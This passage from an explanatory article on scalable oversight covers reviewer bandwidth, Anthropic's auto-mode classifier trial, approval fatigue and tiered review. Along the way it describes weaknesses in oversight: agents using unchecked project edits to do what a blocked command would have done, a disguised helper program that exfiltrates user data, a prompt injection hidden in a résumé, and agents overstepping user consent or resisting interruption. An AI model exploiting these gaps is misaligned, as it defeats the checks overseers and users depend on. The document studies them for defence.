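# Scalable oversight: limited human attention, interruptible agents and values that change in training

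## What is scalable oversight, and what makes it hard?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that produce more work, or harder work, than people can check directly. The overseer is whoever checks the work and can correct it, whether that is one engineer, a team, or people helped by other AI systems. Researchers named the problem in 2016, when it mostly concerned the time and money needed to give feedback during training. It now also covers systems that work alone for hours and systems whose answers no available person can judge.

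Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Suppose a company wants to replace an old payment library throughout a large code base. An engineer describes the task to an agent in the evening and goes home. The agent reads files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again, perhaps hundreds of times, and finishes the change by morning. The self-driving company Nuro already runs research agents overnight, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent. Anthropic writes that human oversight of well-defined projects can be "occasional rather than continuous".

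People can check the agent at four moments. During training, they can judge the model's sample answers and so shape how it behaves in every later job. Before an action, the software can show an approval prompt, a request for permission to take that one action. During the run, the engineer can watch and interrupt. In the morning, someone can read the finished change before it goes into the product.

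Each of these has a drawback. The people who judged sample answers during training never saw this code base. Approval prompts need somebody awake to answer them. The morning reviewer sees the result but few of the steps, and is too late to stop the agent from deleting a database at two o'clock. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most approval prompts, by default on several subscription plans, with an automatic check that allows or blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the user. Passing a decision to a person in this way is called escalation, and it also requires someone to be available to respond.

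### How human judgement gets into a model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number (the reward) for how well they turned out. Training then adjusts the system towards actions that score higher. This is easy to arrange when the task already provides a score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) contrast Atari games, which have a built-in score, with software engineering or running a business, where the goal exists only in the user's intentions.

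In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then scores far more outputs than people could read. This saves a lot of human time, but the reward model only approximates human judgement, based on a limited sample. Where the approximation is wrong, the model being trained can get high scores for bad work, which researchers call reward hacking.

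Leike and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, a manager can see that an app crashes without being able to fix it. But finding a subtle security hole can take as much skill as writing the code properly.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The checkpoint a company tested may differ from the one its engineers now use, which matters for oversight.

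### From costly checks to impossible ones

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the phrase "scalable oversight" for one of its five research problems about accidents in machine learning, though its abstract uses "scalable supervision". The problem arises when the designer knows the right objective, or could learn it by asking a person, but asking takes too much human time to do often.

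"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. The true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody will do that for every training attempt, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a mess swept under the rug passes that test. The robot should also throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray phone. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would catch mistakes, but this could happen only occasionally.

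Amodei and colleagues turned this into a technical problem, semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of its episodes but is graded on all of them. In one variant it can choose which episodes to ask about, but must ask sparingly. A crude solution is to learn only from the scored episodes, which is slow. A better agent would also learn which readily available signals predict the reward, and under what conditions. As a first experiment, they suggested simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes. In this setup, human verdicts are correct but scarce.

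Two years later, researchers dropped that assumption. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arranged tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. There are others a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In a third group, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described some such tasks as "beyond human scale" and gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. People might eventually be able to judge an economic policy from several years of growth figures, but feedback that slow is of little use for training.

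By 2022 the definition included the harder case. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with the question of how to supervise systems more capable than their evaluators, although the 2016 discussion is about sparse rewards. The term is still used loosely. *Human-AI complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues) treats "amplified oversight" as another name for the same research. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, notes that the field has no clear consensus on a definition, and its own definition covers both training and deployment.

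The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties, the time that frequent human evaluation takes and behaviour too complex to evaluate. In practice they occur together, since harder work takes longer to check. For the overnight agent, time is probably the first problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too complex for experts to understand. It notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This evidence doesn't show how many faults go unnoticed, but it makes it hard to believe that people at these companies still read most of the code.

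### Three conditions for oversight

Oversight can prevent harm in the overnight job only if someone notices the fault, someone can stop or correct the agent in time, and whatever people checked beforehand is still true of the model now running. If any one of these fails, the other two may not help.

Noticing problems depends on human bandwidth, which is how much AI output people can review carefully in a given time. If an agent takes 600 actions in a night and each takes a minute to check, checking them all takes ten hours, which is longer than the night. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* separates throughput, the number of judgements a fixed budget allows, from latency, the delay before each judgement arrives. An agent that waits for a slow reviewer loses much of its usefulness, and one that doesn't wait may act before the judgement arrives. Amodei and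 colleagues had already warned that a learning agent might act too often, or too fast, for humans to judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists limited expertise alongside speed as a reason supervision fails to scale. Reviewers can also miss dangers in what they do check. Anthropic found in a trial that paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

Overseers need an agent to be interruptible, meaning that people can stop or redirect it in the middle of a task and it does not learn to seek or avoid this. Part of this is engineering, such as a working stop command and edits that people can undo. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes handover, in which people take over when a system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. An engineer who takes over a half-converted code base, for example, has to understand it first. The other part is the agent's incentives. Leike and colleagues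 list "off-switch problems", in which an agent typically has an incentive to turn itself off or to prevent others from doing so. Interruptibility also allows lighter supervision. Anthropic argues that overseers need not approve every action as long as they are "in a position to intervene when it matters".

The last condition, that old checks still apply, falls under dynamic alignment, which means keeping a system's behaviour in line with what people want as the model or the people change. The term covers two different problems.

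One difficulty is that the model can change during training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses its title phrase for shifts in the values a model expresses during training, where "values" means only the preferences that its answers reveal. The paper puts the same questions on contested topics to successive checkpoints, uses another model to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and subtracts the earlier average from the later one. If the average probability of a supportive answer on immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift is 0.15. A similar comparison would make sense for a coding agent, because the checkpoint that people tested may have asked before deleting files, and a later one may not.

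People's judgements can also change while the model stays the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and some chose differently when they saw the same pair in a later session, so feedback collected once may not match their later judgements. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the further worry that an AI system may shape what people want, which would make their satisfaction weak evidence that it serves them well. Developers can test each new checkpoint of a drifting model against the old standard, but when people's judgements change, the standard itself is in doubt, and somebody has to decide whether a new answer is a change of mind or a lapse of attention.

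### Debate, amplification and distributed feedback

The three families of remedy mainly address the first condition, noticing the fault.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge could settle questions too hard to answer alone.

Amplification makes an overseer more capable by splitting a task into parts and giving the overseer AI help with each. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, a person asks copies of a model smaller questions and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better helper in the next round.

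Distributed feedback collects judgements from many people, each of whom sees or knows only part of what is being judged. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the example of a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease but can rule out a heart condition. They combine many such partial judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right.

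As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production, so the evidence for them comes from theory and experiments.

### Sandwiching, the standard test

If nobody can judge a model's answers, researchers experimenting with oversight can't tell whether it worked. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way round this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgements.

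Cotra's example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. It had learned from a vast amount of text about illness, but by default it would imitate a random internet user. To define this gap precisely, Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as further training on a modest amount of good data, gets it to perform well, and misaligned if it is capable but still performs badly when someone simply asks.

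In the full design, the non-experts can use any tool they like, including the untrustworthy model, but no help from the experts, even material the experts have already written. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs reliably, and then the experts grade it by comparing it with a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the inner loop until they can say whether methods of that type work and how harmful the failures are. The aim is a method that succeeds on the first attempt, because there will be no expert to grade a system that outperforms them all.

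Cotra conceded that her proposal was not designed to expose a model that behaves well only during training. A reader of the post raised another doubt, comparing the non-experts to a business owner who hires a lawyer. The reader argued that even after centuries of practice, an owner who also knows the law would usually get a much better contract than one who doesn't.

Bowman and colleagues ran a first, simplified version. Their participants could only chat with a fixed model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. This made the experiment far easier to run, but it did not test methods that alter the model or measure how well expert supervision would have done. One task used specialised exam questions, and the other used questions about a story of some 5,000 words, with five minutes to answer. Participants using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than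 the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each. On the exam questions, the excluded person scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the others. On the story questions, the scores were 89% and 49%. Both excluded participants had outperformed the model, so they could not represent people who know less than the system they supervise.

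## How much can a human reviewer catch?

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story. A person who approves an agent's actions may have a few seconds for each and hundreds to review in a day. Such a reviewer might miss a dangerous action even if they could judge any single action correctly given enough time.

In the July 2024 post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper on amplification, treats limited human time as the field's central problem. Anyone who runs a powerful AI system has to decide how much human labour to use on checking each action. Shlegeris expects that the first AI systems to transform society will not be much smarter than people. If a company spent its whole budget on checking one action by such a system, its staff could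 probably work out whether the action was safe. But they will have only a few minutes per action, and many actions will be too subtle to judge in that time. The purpose of oversight research is then to get better checking from the same amount of human time.

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* also calls the field “super-human feedback”, which suggests work beyond human judgement, and treats tasks that people can judge competently as a further use for the field's methods. If people cannot judge the work at all, extra hours and extra reviewers will not help. Shlegeris agrees that when actions are subtle enough, there is no longer a difference between review being expensive and being impossible.

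A reader of Shlegeris's post asked what it would mean to understand a maze-solving system's left turn without understanding the whole route. Another commenter answered with the example of an agent that fixes a bug. To judge the fix, a reviewer needs to know parts of the code base, the tests the agent added and what the change was for. Having to learn this context first makes each judgement more work than it looks, but not impossible.

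### Ten agents and one reviewer

Shlegeris uses "label" for anything the overseer produces, such as a score, a preference between two proposed actions or an approval. When one reviewer serves several agents, throughput (how many labels a budget buys) and latency (how long each label takes to arrive) affect each other.

Suppose one person supervises ten coding agents, and each agent raises 30 approval prompts an hour, or 300 in total. If the reviewer spends 20 seconds on each prompt, they clear 180 an hour and fall another 120 behind. To keep up, they can spend only 12 seconds on each.

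If the agents stop work until someone answers, a backlog leaves them idle. An agent that would raise 30 prompts an hour if it never had to wait works for 120 seconds between prompts. When ten such agents share a reviewer who takes 20 seconds per prompt, each agent gets an answer once every 200 seconds, so it works for 120 seconds, waits for 80, and runs at 60% of full speed. Cutting each review to 12 seconds removes most of the waiting, so the reviewer has a strong reason to hurry.

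So far the example assumes that the three-hundredth label is as good as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) disputes this by comparing two automatic guards for the same coding agent. Guard A sends five actions a day to a human reviewer, while Guard B, which most people would call safer, sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, Guard B's reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", and is likely to let a malicious action through, whereas Guard A's reviewer reads all five requests carefully. This is a thought experiment, although Anthropic has since measured something close to it.

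### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran its trial before auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code, became the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

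The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also found that the testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The reviewer with ten agents would reach the fiftieth prompt in under 17 minutes.

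Tiredness could explain this fall, but so could learning, since someone who has seen fifty harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Or the testers who saw the most prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, or how many testers met it early or late. The cause matters because a break would help a tired reviewer but might do little for one who has learned to expect harmless prompts. Whatever the cause, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so most of the failure was there from the start.

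Records of ordinary use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Anthropic therefore compares this figure with how users respond when the agent presents a plan for approval. They reject 39% of plans, which shows that people do object when they have one substantial thing to read. But a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or based on a misunderstanding of the task, so the gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates doesn't measure how much danger people overlook.

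Many users had also stopped reviewing commands one by one. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

### What people add to the classifier

Using both a human reviewer and a classifier is much safer than using either alone only if each catches things the other misses. In Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped only 6 more commands than using the classifier alone.

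| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together they caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, while the classifier alone caught 89.0%. Having a person also read every prompt would have added about half a percentage point.

If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They refused 6. That number is small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the shortfall suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder than average for people. A reviewer who saw only a few prompts might do better on them, but the trial did not test this.

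The trial has several limitations. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in longer runs with fewer interruptions. The testers weren't risking their own code, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Every planted command was also clearly dangerous, which makes the human result more worrying but probably made the classifier look better than it would on subtler commands.

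Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

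The flagged sessions were not a random sample, and this alone could produce the gap. For example, two equally large groups of sessions, one manual and one in auto mode, might each have 63 that went seriously wrong. If the safety system flagged 1,000 sessions in the manual group and 2,625 in the auto group, including all 63 in each, the shares of flagged sessions that went seriously wrong would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though equally many sessions did harm. Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for their riskier work. So the comparison agrees with the trial but adds little evidence for its result.

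### How the classifier decides

Auto mode sends only some actions to the classifier. The user's rules apply first and can allow or forbid particular commands. Actions that only read files generally go ahead, as do most edits inside the project folder, which people can inspect and undo later. The classifier checks most of what remains, such as shell commands and requests to outside services.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's actions in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews that action again with written reasoning, which clears most false alarms. The instructions list what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and what to exempt. The classifier then decides whether the user authorised this particular action. A request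 to "clean up my branches", for instance, does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that an agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and it left out the files and web pages because they might contain hostile instructions.

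When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After repeated blocks, the software goes back to asking the user, and approving the action turns auto mode back on. If the user is away, an interactive session waits at the prompt, possibly overnight. In Anthropic's first description of the system, the software ended a run that had no user to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, it now refuses the action and the agent keeps working. The same documentation lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

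Anthropic's earlier measurements came from its own employees' use. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic wrote that for people who approve every action carefully, auto mode was "arguably a regression", and that it should not replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

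Consent was also the weak point in an outside test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests about running and deploying software in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions that followed. The classifier does not check edits inside the project folder, which made up more than a third of the actions that changed anything. Agents often used these edits to do what a blocked or missing command would have done. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

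Ji and colleagues stress that their requests were deliberately ambiguous, so their result does not contradict Anthropic's. They also tested the version of the classifier available in April, which Anthropic has since changed. After one round of attacks by the AI safety company Apollo Research, for example, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Still, the classifier caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands, 83% of real overreach and 19% of dangerous actions on ambiguous requests. It seems to do worse the more the answer depends on what the user meant. People ought to have an advantage there, at least when reviewing work they asked for themselves, but Ji and colleagues did not test people on the same cases.

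Some dangers are hard to see in the command itself. Simon Willison, a programmer who commented on the announcement the next day, accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval but wanted more independent confirmation. He pointed out that 11% of the commands had still got through. He also imagined a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before its tests. The helper secretly sends out the user's data, but the command to run it would look ordinary to a classifier and to most people.

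### Approval fatigue outside the trial

Researchers call it "approval fatigue" when people get so used to confirmation prompts that they approve them without thinking. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

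The prompts themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt shows only the script's name, not what its code will do to the user's files. More time per prompt would not help much in such a case unless the reviewer used it to open the script.

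Reviewing code carefully does not seem to stop developers from approving an agent's actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Careful code review is not enough because an action can do harm that never appears in the finished code. For example, an agent can read a password file or delete data and still hand over a good program.

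Knowing about the risks wasn't associated with closer review either. Of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after they adjusted for how often people used agents and how long they had been using them. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without looking.

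These are self-reports from volunteers, so we can't use them to work out how many dangerous actions got through. One possible remedy is to inspect diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed. Developers who did this were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. They may just be more careful people, but most other review habits showed no clear link with how people approved actions. There were two exceptions. Developers who checked edge cases were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands without close review, and those who consulted documentation were more likely to let an agent read secrets without close review. Wu and colleagues think that having something concrete to check may help.

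*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings make people more alert. The study gave 303 participants ordinary tasks to do with an AI agent, such as choosing the best job candidate. Each agent was secretly working against its user. In the hiring task, it did so because of an instruction hidden in a résumé. Some participants saw a single notice at the start, some saw a reminder beside every answer, and others were interrupted by an alert whenever the agent produced something suspicious. Afterwards, 8.6% of the first group, 20% of the second and 25% of the third said they had noticed, or might have noticed, something unusual.

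Interrupting people therefore seems to help, but three quarters of those who got the alert still didn't notice the attack. The alert helped most where checking was easy. For a cover letter, it raised the share who noticed from 6.3% to 40%. For a travel booking, where people had to compare details, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing alerts, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

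There are two reasons for caution about these figures. First, Li and colleagues report groups of 101, 103 and 99 people in their design but 183, 60 and 60 in their results, and do not explain the difference. Second, the alerts appeared at the right moment because the experimenters had planted the attacks. In normal use, another system would first have to detect that an answer was suspicious.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

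The evidence so far concerns single sessions, but industrial automation raises a longer-term worry. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators brought a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it overshoot the target and oscillate around it. An operator who only watches gradually loses this skill, but still has to take over in the most difficult situations.

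Watching is also hard. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary named after Bainbridge's paper, quotes Bainbridge on experiments from around 1950 that found even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The commentary applies this to drivers who must be ready to take over from a self-driving car. Approval prompts differ because each one demands a response, but the dangerous ones are just as rare.

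In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who rely on agents get less practice at gathering evidence and questioning what they see, the skills they need to supervise agents well. Beginners may never acquire these skills. Users of more capable agents are less prepared to notice when the agent goes wrong.

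Anthropic's trial is good evidence that reviewers miss most dangerous commands, and fairly good evidence that they miss more of them as a session goes on. The evidence that skills decline over months of use is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research in several fields, on developers' own accounts, and on what they call initial evidence that people who write essays with AI show less connectivity between brain regions. It is reasonable to infer that supervising coding agents has a similar effect, but confirming this still requires a study that follows the same reviewers over time.

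Mitchell and colleagues then describe a loop that could make matters worse. Companies commonly train models on human feedback, and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. A tired reviewer approves quickly. If a company counts those approvals as successes, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make the next reviewer even less careful. They connect this with reward hacking, because the human reviewer is the part of the scoring system that the model learns to exploit.

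A rough calculation suggests that a company might learn little from such approvals. Users reject about 3% of all prompts, and testers late in a session rejected about 5% of dangerous ones. The two figures come from different groups of people, but if both held for one reviewer, that reviewer would be only about 1.7 times as likely to reject a dangerous command as an ordinary one. If the reviewer instead rejected 17% of dangerous commands, as testers did early in a session, the ratio would be nearly six. A model trained on the later responses would get a much weaker signal to avoid danger, and features unrelated to safety could easily outweigh it.

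This part of the argument is inference. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not show that any company trains agents on approvals of this kind, or that reviewers' tiredness has changed a model. They do cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, which makes the later steps plausible.

Their remedies aim to keep reviewers alert and skilled. One is to slow approval down deliberately so that people think first, for instance by asking them to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption an approval rests on. Employers can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's trial did much the same,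 once per person. An employer could do it continuously and give reviewers a rest after a miss, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

They did not test these measures, and existing experiments support some more than others. Li and colleagues' results favour friction, provided that checking is easy. Rotation looks less promising as a way to catch dangerous commands. At best it would restore the catch rate of a fresh reviewer, which was about 17% in Anthropic's trial. At 20 seconds per prompt, it would also need a new reviewer roughly every quarter of an hour. Practice without AI addresses the slower loss of skill, so a single-session trial could not show whether it works.

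Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to overseeing agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a multi-step plan, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This is a fair account of why the task is harder, but it doesn't show that people won't get better at it. Another objection is that clearer explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that the reader must still be alert, and that explanations can increase trust in an agent that is wrong.

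The most immediate obstacles to deliberate friction are user resistance and the time it takes. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less. If friction doubled the time per prompt to 40 seconds, the reviewer with ten agents would clear 90 of the 300 prompts in an hour, so an employer could use it for only a minority of actions and would have to choose which ones.

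## Where should scarce human attention go?

If a reviewer can check only 90 of 300 prompts in an hour, the other 210 get an automatic check or none at all. Taking prompts in order of arrival would waste most of that hour on routine commands. To prevent as much harm as possible, the reviewer should start with the actions that have the highest product of three numbers: the chance that the action is harmful, the size of the harm, and the chance that a person looking at the action would notice the harm.

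The value of a review depends on how likely the reviewer is to notice a problem, as well as on how risky the action is. Suppose an agent wants to run a setup script that has a 10% chance of doing $10,000 of damage. If the prompt shows only the script's name, a reviewer might have a 5% chance of spotting the problem, so the review saves $50 on average. A command to delete a folder might have only a 2% chance of doing the same damage, but if a reviewer would catch the mistake 60% of the time, that review saves $120. Reviewing the script is therefore a worse use of the reviewer's time, even though the script is more dangerous, and it needs some other safeguard, such as a trial run on a copy of the data. If some reviews take longer than others, the reviewer should compare the savings per minute.

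### Twenty reviews for a thousand actions

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A reviewer has time to check 20 actions and spots half of the harmful ones they see. If the 20 are chosen at random, they include 0.2 harmful actions on average, so the reviewer catches 0.1 a day, or one every ten days. Now suppose an automatic filter chooses the 20, and they include 8 of the 10 harmful actions. The reviewer then catches 4 a day, forty times as many, but misses the other 4 and never sees the 2 that the filter didn't flag.

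At this point a better reviewer would help more than a better filter. A perfect filter would raise the number of harmful actions caught from 4 to 5, while a reviewer who spotted three quarters of the harmful actions they saw would raise it to 6. A more cautious filter could make things worse. If it flagged 100 actions, including all 10 harmful ones, a reviewer who checked 20 of them at random would on average see 2 harmful actions and catch 1. A filter that ranks actions is safer, because the reviewer can start at the top and stop when time runs out.

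Filtering might also make the reviewer more alert, because 40% of the flagged actions are harmful, compared with 1% of all actions. That would help if the testers in Anthropic's trial missed more harmful commands later on because they had learned to expect harmless ones.

### When should an agent stop and ask?

An escalation policy sets out when an agent must pause for a person and when it may carry on. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes this as weighing the delay an interruption causes and the attention it takes against the risk of letting the agent act alone.

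The rule above can set the threshold for asking a person. Suppose an interruption costs $2 and the reviewer notices half of all mistakes. For an action that could do $10,000 of permanent damage, asking is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1 in 2,500. For an edit that would cost $20 to undo, the chance has to be above 1 in 5. This difference is a reason to sort actions by whether people can reverse them. Foster argues that the services agents use should state which actions are reversible, and that agents should need a stronger justification for irreversible ones.

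Edits that are easy to undo can still need human attention, though. In their study of auto mode, Ji and colleagues found that agents can use such edits to get around a blocked command. And undoing an edit that published a password doesn't make the password secret again.

Some decisions do not require judgement from the agent or the reviewer. Foster recommends enforcing the most important limits with a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent, such as a sandbox or a spending cap, that stops unsafe actions whatever the agent proposes. People can then concentrate on cases that no fixed limit covers. Foster's paper is conceptual and does not test any of these policies.

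### Tiered review

In tiered review, one set of checkers sees every case and passes the difficult ones to more specialised checkers, often with a person at the top. Hospitals divide work among nurses, physicians and specialists in a similar way. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI version built for medical safety questions.

In their system, one model picks the roles a case needs, such as nurse, cardiologist or ethicist, and a router assigns AI agents in those roles to three tiers. Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a yes or no on escalation. Either a single yes or a joint decision by the tier is enough to propose moving the case up. The next tier can accept the case or return it with comments. A final model reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the assessment.

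The system can also escalate to a human clinician, and often does so when an agent reports more than 90% confidence but rates the risk as high or critical. Escalation therefore depends on the size of the possible harm as well as on uncertainty, as it should under the multiplication rule.

Kim and colleagues report that the system beat the alternatives on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks, by up to 8.2%. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it chose the intended action in 62% of medical triage scenarios, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe medical answers, it responded appropriately 64.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a debate among models. The error ranges of the last two figures overlap, and another AI model did the grading.

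The lowest tier mattered most. Removing its three agents reduced safety more than removing the middle tier or the single agent at the top. That comparison is not quite fair, because the tiers differ in size, but another experiment supports the same conclusion. Putting the strongest models in the lowest tier was almost as safe as using them in every tier, while putting the weakest models there was less safe. These results suggest that a company should use its best model in the lowest tier rather than save it for the hardest cases, because a case that the lowest tier wrongly clears never reaches a better checker.

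Kim and colleagues report that the tiers absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors before the errors could compound, and overruled correct agents in fewer than 8.4% of cases. Even at best, about three quarters of the errors remained. Whether the tiers help overall depends on how accurate the agents already are. Suppose the tiers correct 24% of wrong answers and spoil 8.4% of right ones. They would add about 10 correct answers and lose 5 for an agent that gets 60 out of 100 right, but add about 2 and lose nearly 8 for an agent that gets 90 right.

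In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60% without introducing errors into assessments that were already correct.

### Letting the AI's confidence decide

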